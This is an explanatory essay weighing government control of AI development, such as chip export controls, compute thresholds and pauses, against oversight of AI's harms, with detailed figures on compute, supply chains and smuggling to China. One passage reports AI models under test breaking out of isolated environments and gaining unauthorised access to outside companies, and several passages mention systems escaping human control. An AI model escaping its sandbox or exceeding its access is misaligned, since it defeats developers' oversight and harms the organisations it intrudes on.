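# Controlling AI Development or Overseeing Its Effects: The Arguments on Each Side

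## What direct control and oversight of effects mean

Governments have two broad ways to limit harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Direct control means government limits on the inputs, training, pace or release of AI systems, such as a ban on selling certain chips abroad or an order to delay a new model. Oversight of effects means rules, liability and defences that apply to the uses and harms of AI, regardless of which systems exist. It includes laws against computer intrusion and public money to help hospitals secure their networks.

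Legislators already regulate both AI development and its effects, often without distinguishing the two. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The press uses the label "AI bills" for measures on deepfakes, biased decision-making software and rogue AI systems alike. The choice between the two approaches became a national dispute in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Critics of such limits reply that capabilities spread too fast for the limits to last,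 and that governments should prepare society for AI instead.

### How developers build and run a model

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights. During pretraining, the first stage, the model processes enormous amounts of text and predicts each next fragment, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly after each prediction to make the right answer more likely. During reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When people use the trained model, it computes answers to their requests while its weights stay fixed. This is called inference.

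Training and inference both use compute, the computing power that comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Developers count it in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb for language models is that pretraining takes six FLOP per weight for each fragment of text. A model with 100 billion weights (10^11) and 10 trillion fragments of training text (10^13) therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Inference takes about two FLOP per weight for each fragment, so this training run takes as much compute as producing some 30 trillion fragments of answers. Training a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, requires a very large number of chips for a single project, while answering one user's question requires very little compute.

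All this work produces a file. At two bytes per weight, the file for the model in the example is 200 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a cheap external drive. A developer that keeps the file on its own servers and sells access can screen requests and cut off customers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify it. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that most of China's AI companies publish their best models this way.

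### One cyberattack, from the damage back to the chips

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a criminal who uses a general-purpose model to write spear phishing messages, which are deceptive emails tailored to particular employees. One email gets the criminal into an arms manufacturer's files, which a foreign state then buys. A government could have acted at any of six points in this sequence.

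Oversight of effects can begin with the damage. The European Union's NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires power companies, hospitals and other important organisations to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident, which gives others a chance to contain it. The duty is the same whether a person or a model wrote the email. Bernardi and colleagues add that a target can prepare in advance by placing false documents on its servers to mislead a buyer or, for attacks on infrastructure, by having spare capacity and rapid repair plans.

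Oversight can also apply one step earlier, to the use of the model. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation, which should deter some attackers. But a criminal law needs an offender, and AI models have carried out attacks that nobody asked for. In July 2026 the developer OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations from test environments, and Meta acknowledged a similar break-in, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). A law written for human intruders is little help in such cases, though liability for the developer could fill part of the gap.

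Rules on releasing a model fall between direct control and oversight of effects. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process in which developers share frontier models with the US government before releasing them to the public, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes. The Sanders-Casar bill would go further and require federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Blocking a release counts as direct control because it limits the system itself, but the model already exists and its developer can still use it inside the company, which is known as internal deployment. The conditions on a release also tend to concern uses, such as a duty to watch for customers who try to hack. A company that serves the model from its own machines can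 tighten those conditions later. It cannot do so with an open-weight model, and Bernardi and colleagues point out that small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards from weights they hold. Once the weights are public, direct control over that model ends and only oversight of its effects remains.

The break-ins of 2026 happened during testing, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent them. Rules on the trained model can apply earlier. In their bill summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose a federal agency that would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. According to the commentator thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte, would require developers to report the risks of internal use and would create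 an emergency shutdown power. Removing a dangerous capability is harder than it sounds, because a model that can find software flaws to exploit can also find them to repair.

Some laws attach duties to the training run that produces a model if the run passes a compute threshold, meaning a set amount of training compute. More recently, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

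Direct control can extend as far as the chips used for AI and the buildings that house them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the Senate in March, would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards.

Controls become somewhat less precise with each step back along this chain. An official inspecting a chip order cannot tell whether the chips will train a model used for phishing or one used for drug research. Curl and Rozenshtein, who divide the industry into seven stages from chip makers to end users, conclude that measures near the chip end are blunter and best suit harms that officials can recognise without knowing the context. They consider such harms rare, since the ability that produces phishing emails also produces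 ordinary marketing copy. However, blunt measures can work even when nobody has foreseen the particular attack, and they apply to a model that misbehaves in the laboratory as well as to one used by a criminal.

### Whether control can work, and whether it is worth the cost

Opponents of direct control often argue both that it is impractical and that it is undesirable. Amodei, who favours a slower pace, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recommends an alternative as "more realistic and less authoritarian" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The two claims need different evidence. Whether control can work depends on such things as how many firms can make the chips, how well inspectors can find those chips and how fast cheaper training methods appear. Whether it is desirable depends on the harm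 it would prevent, the benefits people would lose and the powers governments would gain.

Whether controls on AI development are feasible and whether they are desirable are separate questions. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, published in Mint, proposes a "hardwired pause", which would replace today's AI chips with chips that can run approved models but not train new ones. It argues that a global pause is feasible and could last a decade or more. That would still leave open whether ten years without new frontier models is desirable. Oh Se-jung, a physicist and former president of Seoul National University, accepts the need for safeguards but doubts that governments could enforce an agreement, because data centres are far smaller than uranium enrichment plants and each developer fears that a rival will cheat.

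The answers also affect each other. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the example of nuclear weapons. Nonproliferation took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. If AI has no comparable bottleneck, a government could make a similar effort and achieve much less. Bernardi and colleagues argue that as training becomes cheaper, a rule that applies at a fixed level of capability covers ever smaller actors, perhaps one day private individuals, and so becomes both more intrusive and harder to enforce. They think a rule for only the most capable models of the day might stay workable for longer.

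The same two questions should be asked about oversight of effects, although its supporters raise them less often. Defences can fail. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that liability also has a drawback, because victims bear the harm first and must then seek compensation through legal processes that may be slow and expensive.

### Wheeler's wind and Collingridge's dilemma

*History's message about regulating AI*, a Brookings piece by former US Federal Communications Commission chairman Tom Wheeler, uses history to argue for overseeing AI's effects. Wheeler compared regulating the technology itself to regulating the wind, which affects everything it touches but can't be captured. He argued that governments should protect against the effects instead. They regulated railway rates and worker safety rather than tracks and switches, and fair access to the telegraph rather than its wires. Wheeler also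 argued that people who propose to regulate AI might mean different things, such as weapons, jobs, privacy or market power, and that a useful rule has to start from one of these.

The railway precedent is less clear-cut than Wheeler suggested. In 1893 Congress responded to the deaths of railway workers by requiring automatic couplers and power brakes on trains. Lawmakers learned from the harm what to fix, but they fixed it by regulating the equipment. Wheeler assumed that thinking machines were not on the horizon, whereas Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, now describe AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity. Wheeler also conceded that speed is a difficulty. The spindle took almost 120 years to spread beyond Europe, which left time for rules to catch up, and AI leaves no such time. This weakens the case for waiting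 for effects to appear, but not the case for building defences in advance.

In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, David Krueger (2026), an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, in effect replies to Wheeler, whom he doesn't name. He writes that AI development "isn't a force of nature" but a multi-trillion-dollar investment in physical devices. The comparison to wind fits training methods and published weights fairly well, since they spread as information at almost no cost, while Krueger's description fits chips, which inspectors can count.

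Timing is another difficulty. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge observed that a young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows its effects well enough to say what to change. By the time the effects are plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In his example, an early British royal commission on the motor car thought the most serious problem with cars was dust from untarred roads.

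Supporters of direct control see the dilemma as a reason for governments to act while they still can. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges them to move "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Opponents think this would repeat the royal commission's mistake. Preventive rules require a forecast, as Curl and Rozenshtein note, and for a technology with so many applications, the forecast may produce rules that are far too broad. A government that responds to actual harms can learn from them, although this helps little if the harm is irreversible.

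The choice therefore depends largely on how far AI has already developed. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones, but that today's models reveal enough for extra time to be useful. If he is right, some effects are visible in 2026 while control is still possible. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse, and both camps can also appeal to that advice. Supporters of direct control can argue that a government can lift a pause, whereas nobody can recall published weights. Their opponents can reply that a new regulator may be hard to abolish, and Fist and colleagues warn against creating one that is likely to be misused, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

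Few participants want only one of the two approaches. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to limits on AI systems, and Fist and colleagues recommend preparing both for pacing, a deliberate slowing of frontier capabilities, and for greater resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They do so while unsure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. The quarrel is mostly about which approach should carry the weight:

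- Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, rely chiefly on resilience and expect drastic controls to make matters worse.
- Toner would use the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, to build defences.
- Amodei wants government-backed pacing, outside evaluators inside the companies and continued export controls, but no halt.
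- Krueger wants an indefinite international moratorium that governments enforce through the chips.
- Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until a new federal agency has rules in place.

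## Why concentrated computing power might make control possible

To limit AI development, a government has to control something developers need. Training a model takes data, algorithms (the methods the model uses to learn from the data), computing power and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that computing power is the easiest of these to govern, because large amounts of it can be detected, withheld and measured, and because a few firms dominate its supply chain.

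Concentrated computing power makes control possible only if frontier models require a lot of compute. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used for notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350 million-fold in 13 years. Developers paid for this growth because it reliably produced better models. Researchers have also found scaling laws, in which a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as compute, data and the number of weights increase. But algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability.

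### Compute compared with data and algorithms

Large AI data centres are hard to hide. They hold tens of thousands of chips in buildings that can cover several football fields. They can cost several billion dollars, and they need permits and a large supply of power. The research group Epoch AI finds them through company announcements, news reports, social media posts and satellite images, and estimates their computing power partly from permit documents. It measured the grounds of three of the best-known American sites on satellite images that anyone can download for free. Algorithms are harder to track, because they leave no such evidence and a researcher can carry one on a laptop.

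Detection has limits. An owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden underground. Most large data centres also hold general-purpose computers, so a satellite image does not show whether a building is used for AI.

Whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Chips also have limited capacity, so one user's work takes computing time away from another's. Nobody can withhold data or algorithms in this way once they are public. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

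Inspectors can also measure compute by counting the chips at a site and looking up how many operations each performs per second. This sets an upper limit on what the site could train in a given time. Sastry and colleagues rate data and algorithms as harder to quantify, and talent as harder still, since measures such as citation counts are a poor guide to what a team can build. Comparing different kinds of chip is somewhat less exact, because real performance depends on the task. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of operations by that of the H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia.

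### From the lithography machine to the data centre

Few companies handle AI chips before they reach a data centre. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that this makes new chips easier to track and leaves fewer factories to monitor. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Akimitsu (2026) compares how concentrated the steps in this supply chain are on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use. The index is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. US authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu's figures are below, with a dash where only the leading share is known.

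| Step | Leader | Share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines for the most advanced chips | ASML | 100% | about 10,000 |
| Fabrication of the most advanced logic chips | Taiwan | 92% | – |
| High-bandwidth memory | largest of three firms | about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 |
| Supply of AI chips | Nvidia | about 86% | – |
| Cloud infrastructure | three largest firms | 63% | 1,410 |

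Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Mint reports that each machine travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and that its mirrors come from a single German firm, Zeiss. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think a manufacturer could make high-end chips without it, but much less efficiently.

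Factories use these machines to make logic chips, which do the arithmetic. Akimitsu reports that 92% of the most advanced ones come from Taiwan, home of the manufacturer TSMC, but the figure is from a 2021 study, so the current share may differ. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the logic and feeds it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all of this memory. TSMC then joins the logic and memory into a working unit, a step called advanced packaging. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, logic, memory and packaging have all been in tight supply since 2023, so a customer who loses one supplier cannot easily find another.

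Controls may work better on packaging and memory than on logic. Epoch AI estimates that four designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the main type of advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic. Limiting that memory or packaging would affect little besides AI chips, while limiting advanced logic would also affect products such as phones.

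Chip design is a weaker bottleneck than Nvidia's 86% suggests. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* reports that Google holds around a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed itself. Those chips therefore make up nearly a fifth of the total, so Nvidia's share of computing power must be lower than 86%. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of Google's chip shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

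Most finished chips go to a few very large companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Many developers rent from them. In early 2026 OpenAI got its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A government that wanted to stop either developer could act through its suppliers. It would also need to watch other customers, because Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI compute goes to customers other than the leading laboratories.

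The United States has most of this compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. But the US government does not control the whole supply chain. It needs Dutch cooperation on lithography, Taiwanese cooperation on fabrication and South Korean cooperation on memory. China has leverage too, since it produces about 99% of the world's gallium, a metal used in chips. It began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

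Governments are also paying to make the supply chain less concentrated. The United States and the European Union have each put about $50 billion into subsidies for chip manufacturing. Akimitsu sees the bottlenecks as a strategic weakness and looks to industrial policy to build more capacity. *The Closing Window* treats the same concentration as an asset to preserve, and advises governments to let chipmaking equipment spread only to countries likely to comply with future inspections. These aims conflict less than they seem to, because a new TSMC factory in an allied country adds a site to inspect but not a rival supplier. A second supply chain outside the reach of any agreement would weaken control far more.

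### The size of a large training run

A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs that used more than 10^26 operations. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. If they average 40% of the peak, or 4 × 10^14 operations per second, each chip performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. A run of 10^26 operations would then take about 2.9 million chip-days, or about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. At about $5.60 an hour for each chip, the rental price that Sastry and colleagues used, the run would cost about $390 million.

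A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, according to the same source, so 32,000 chips need about 41 megawatts before cooling, storage and the network between servers. According to Epoch AI, a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so the whole site would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes use.

A site of this size needs an industrial building, heavy cooling equipment and a large grid connection, all visible from outside. But it would not stand out among other data centres. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment, some 25 times as much as the servers in the example use. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that about 140 data centres above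 100 megawatts existed in 2023.

The absence of 32,000 chips would also go unnoticed, because they are only about 0.2% of the world total for January 2026 given in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If China has a tenth of that total, it could carry out more than 40 runs of that size at once. Even if a government cut off all new supplies, the chips already in use would remain, and the Mint article concedes that countries might not sustain a pause without a thorough census of existing chips.

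A run of 10^26 FLOP also no longer needs an exceptional data centre. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre had the computing power of 80,000 H100s in August 2024, enough to finish the run in 36 days. By June 2025 the largest had the computing power of 300,000, enough to finish in under ten days.

The number of chips needed grows in proportion to the size of the run. At 10^27 FLOP, the developer would need about 320,000 H100s for 90 days and more than 400 megawatts, about half the average demand of San Diego. At 10^25 FLOP, 3,200 chips and four megawatts would be enough, and an existing data centre could house them without attracting notice. A developer can also use a smaller site by taking longer. Over a full year, the 10^26 run needs only about 8,000 H100s and ten megawatts. Newer chips also reduce the number needed. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations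 per second as an H100, so about 14,000 of them could finish the same run in 90 days. Splitting the run among several sites would make each one less conspicuous.

Inspectors who find a site still have to learn what its chips are doing. From outside, training looks much like inference for paying customers. The Mint article argues that a country secretly trying to go well beyond today's frontier models would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, while convincing the world that they were being used for inference. Without checks inside the building, this deception would be difficult but not obviously impossible. *The Closing Window* reports that mechanisms to distinguish training from inference are still at an early stage and would have to withstand attacks by governments.

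### How far the comparison with uranium holds

Supporters of control often compare AI chips to enriched uranium. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the two similar strategic weight and proposes that governments track chips much as they track nuclear material, by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and adding features that report a chip's location.

The parallel is closest in production. A frontier model requires costly data centres, much as a uranium bomb requires costly industrial plants for enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Chips are even easier to control in one respect, because some steps in their production have only one manufacturer. By comparison, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, oversees a list of goods with both civilian and nuclear uses, and each has between 6 and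 59 manufacturers, according to Sastry and colleagues. But chips are harder to control at borders, because guards can't find them with a radiation detector.

Peaceful and military uses are also easier to separate in nuclear technology than in AI. Klyman and Piliero (2024) explain in *AI and the A-bomb* that power stations can run without bomb-grade uranium, so a country can have nuclear energy while giving up the steps needed for a weapon. The United States has such arrangements with nearly 50 countries. Klyman and Piliero see no equivalent dividing line in AI, so a government that denies a country AI chips also denies it the benefits of AI.

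Sastry and colleagues answer part of this objection. They estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so controls could leave phones, laptops and games consoles alone. AI chip designers used 12% of advanced logic in 2025, so the share of high-end production has probably risen a good deal since. The argument also covers only ordinary computing. AI chips themselves do mostly peaceful work, and limits on them would still hinder that work.

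The most serious weakness in the comparison is that a trained model's weights can be copied. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like the uranium itself. Enriched uranium stays scarce and heavy, and someone who obtains a bomb design still has to find the material. But a data centre produces a file, and anyone who obtains the weights can skip training, the stage at which chips were a bottleneck.

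Defenders of the comparison conclude that governments need to guard the weights as well as the chips. Hendrycks and colleagues propose controlling chips and strengthening security at AI companies to prevent theft. Their nonproliferation plan is less ambitious than a worldwide limit on AI. It aims to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and small pariah states, and it relies on deterrence between great powers. Sastry and colleagues want safeguards in place before developers release the weights of dangerous models.

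Critics also doubt that the bottleneck will last. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) calls the dominance of a few chip firms temporary, because Chinese companies have strong incentives to catch up. Evidence from 2026 suggests that catching up will take years. Epoch AI expects China's Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. That forecast depends on export controls, which could be loosened or evaded.

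AI Frontiers makes a better objection about the value of second-best technology. Even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, so keeping a country from its first bomb achieves a great deal. AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves, and if models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most business, military and criminal purposes, a control that keeps a rival a year behind achieves much less. It would still help if the danger came only from the most capable models, as it would with a system that could escape human control.

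The history of nuclear controls gives both sides some support. Sastry and colleagues say inspections and export controls are part of the reason few states have the bomb and no terrorist group has used one. They also note that governments built the system in response to crises rather than in advance, and that it did not stop North Korea from getting the bomb.

### Large training runs, small ones and finished models

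Because computing power is concentrated, governments have leverage over very large training runs. They can see the sites, identify the owners and cut off the supply of new chips. This leverage increases with the size of the run, so it is strongest against a developer who wants to go well beyond the current frontier, and most relevant to dangers that only the most capable systems would pose.

Small training runs are harder to control, and some of them may be dangerous. The 2023 executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, and one model appeared to exceed it by early 2024. Under the assumptions above, a run of that size needs 32 chips, or four servers, for 90 days. Satellites will not find four servers, and a rule covering every machine of that size would apply to university laboratories and ordinary businesses and intrude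 much more on privacy.

Compute gives governments some control over finished models, but only when many people use them. A popular service needs thousands of chips, so a cloud company could shut it down after an incident, but a single copy of a frontier model needs perhaps a few dozen. Klyman and Piliero, despite their doubts about the nuclear comparison, agree that governments can restrict who builds the most advanced models, but they think it is nearly impossible to stop a model from spreading once it is built. Sastry and colleagues also expect compute controls to delay the spread of a capability more often than they prevent it. They advise using the most powerful systems, while these are still governable, to develop defences against the weaker ones that will escape control.

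## Chip export controls as a test of direct control

US export controls on AI chips, and on the machines that make them, are the longest trial of direct control so far. They began in October 2022, so there are four years of evidence on whether a government can slow AI development by limiting the supply of chips. The controls mainly target China and do not limit American developers.

### How the controls work

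The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. A company needs a licence to send China a chip above a set performance level. BIS may review applications case by case or under a presumption of denial, which means it normally refuses them. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods.

The main measure of a chip is its total processing performance (TPP). This is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000.

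Restricting only chip sales would leave China free to make its own chips, so the United States also restricts sales of chipmaking equipment, with help from the Netherlands and Japan. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, BIS widened its equipment rules in October 2023, apparently to match Dutch and Japanese restrictions.

### From the 2022 rules to those of late 2026

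The 2022 rules depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so a designer could avoid them by slowing that connection. In October 2023 BIS replaced this test with performance density, which relates a chip's computing performance to its area. It also extended licensing to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips through them. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip that complied, the H20. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the Commerce Department restricted them too in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). BIS had also tightened the equipment rules again in December 2024 and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024).

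The government then loosened its policy, starting by lifting the H20 restrictions in July 2025. In August President Trump said that Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from sales of high-end chips to China, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). In December he announced that the companies could sell China the much stronger H200 and its AMD equivalent for a 25% fee, as JD Supra (2026) reports. BIS made the change in January 2026.

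The looser policy had little effect on deliveries. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026 but that none had shipped. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China. The Chinese government had also restricted imports of the H20 after the United States allowed sales again.

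In November 2026 BIS tightened the rules once more, mainly because Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. The main rules in force in early December are:

- Chips more powerful than the H200, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, face a presumption of denial for China.
- Applications to sell the H200 and weaker chips to China get case-by-case review if the chip's TPP is below 21,000. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its US shipments, and an independent American laboratory must test samples.
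- Chips for a data centre anywhere in the world need a licence if the site gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, remote access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule can also apply to chips already installed, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates now need licences too, with some exceptions, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

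The remote-access limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At an average of 40% of peak speed, those chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP and about a year to complete one of 10^25. A Chinese company can therefore rent enough chips abroad for small projects without triggering the rule, but not enough to train a frontier model.

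The November rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration plan for worldwide chip licensing that the government never enforced. The plan would also have controlled exports of advanced models' weights. The government did briefly use export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### How much compute China has

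Epoch AI estimates from customs data that about a tenth of the world's AI compute is in China. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a lower figure, just over 5% at the end of 2025, for chips that Chinese companies own. It divides estimated chip sales among owners using company accounts, analysts' estimates and data on capital spending. The lower figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 3% of the world total. Including them would narrow the gap between the two estimates.

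Neither figure includes what Chinese companies rent abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that cloud companies do not publish this amount, if they track it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up supply, including a guess for rented chips, and gets the equivalent of about 2.7 million H100s. A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated how much compute China's AI services would need and got 2.8 million. The close match adds only limited confidence, because the second analyst admits to a good deal of guesswork.

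China's own chip production is far behind Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million. Huawei's best chip has about half the computing speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Adjusted for performance, Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, against Nvidia's 23 million. Epoch AI reached the Huawei figure by adding up the memory available for each type of chip, including stockpiles and smuggled parts, and its median estimate matches a press report of Huawei's plans. If most of the 880,000 chips the Commerce Department approved were H200s, which have about the same TPP as H100s, delivering them would have given China as much computing power as Huawei's output for the year.

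Equipment controls account for much of this weakness. China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so its leading manufacturer, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. High-bandwidth memory is a bigger problem at present, because Chinese firms make only small quantities of it. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained logic from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so even China's domestic chips have depended on foreign suppliers.

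Huawei has nevertheless built a large data centre in Inner Mongolia with its own chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates, partly from the site's cooling equipment, that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the computing power of the largest American site, but in theory it is enough to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks. Less mature software probably makes the real time longer.

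Chinese companies give conflicting accounts of the chip shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI developer DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) found similar caution across the industry. But a Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the US limits, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Both sides have an interest in their accounts, since Huawei wants to sell chips and developers want to buy Nvidia's. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* reports that the delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. If this is true, the controls have made large training runs in China harder and more expensive but have not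 prevented them.

### How many chips smugglers bring in

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate blends two calculations:

- One adds up indictments and press investigations about chips that left legitimate supply chains, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then subtracts something for false or exaggerated allegations and adds a larger amount for cases that nobody detected.
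- The other starts from the Chinese resale market and multiplies the number of sellers by the chips each one handles. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so reporters can find and interview some of the sellers.

The range is wide largely because the detection rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's central assumption is that investigators and journalists find a quarter of the smuggling, but it allows for anything between 10% and 80%. In an earlier paper, the think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 169,000. This is weak confirmation because Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from that paper.

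Trade records are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, though trade statistics can disagree for other reasons.

### Have the controls slowed China?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware controls will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, partly because of smuggling but mainly because they rest on an outdated, hardware-centred view of AI. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* likewise argues that compute controls get too much attention, and recommends protecting and monitoring AI systems where people use them instead. The record of Chinese models gives these critics some support. The models have trailed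 the American frontier by about seven months on average, a modest lag for a country with so much less compute.

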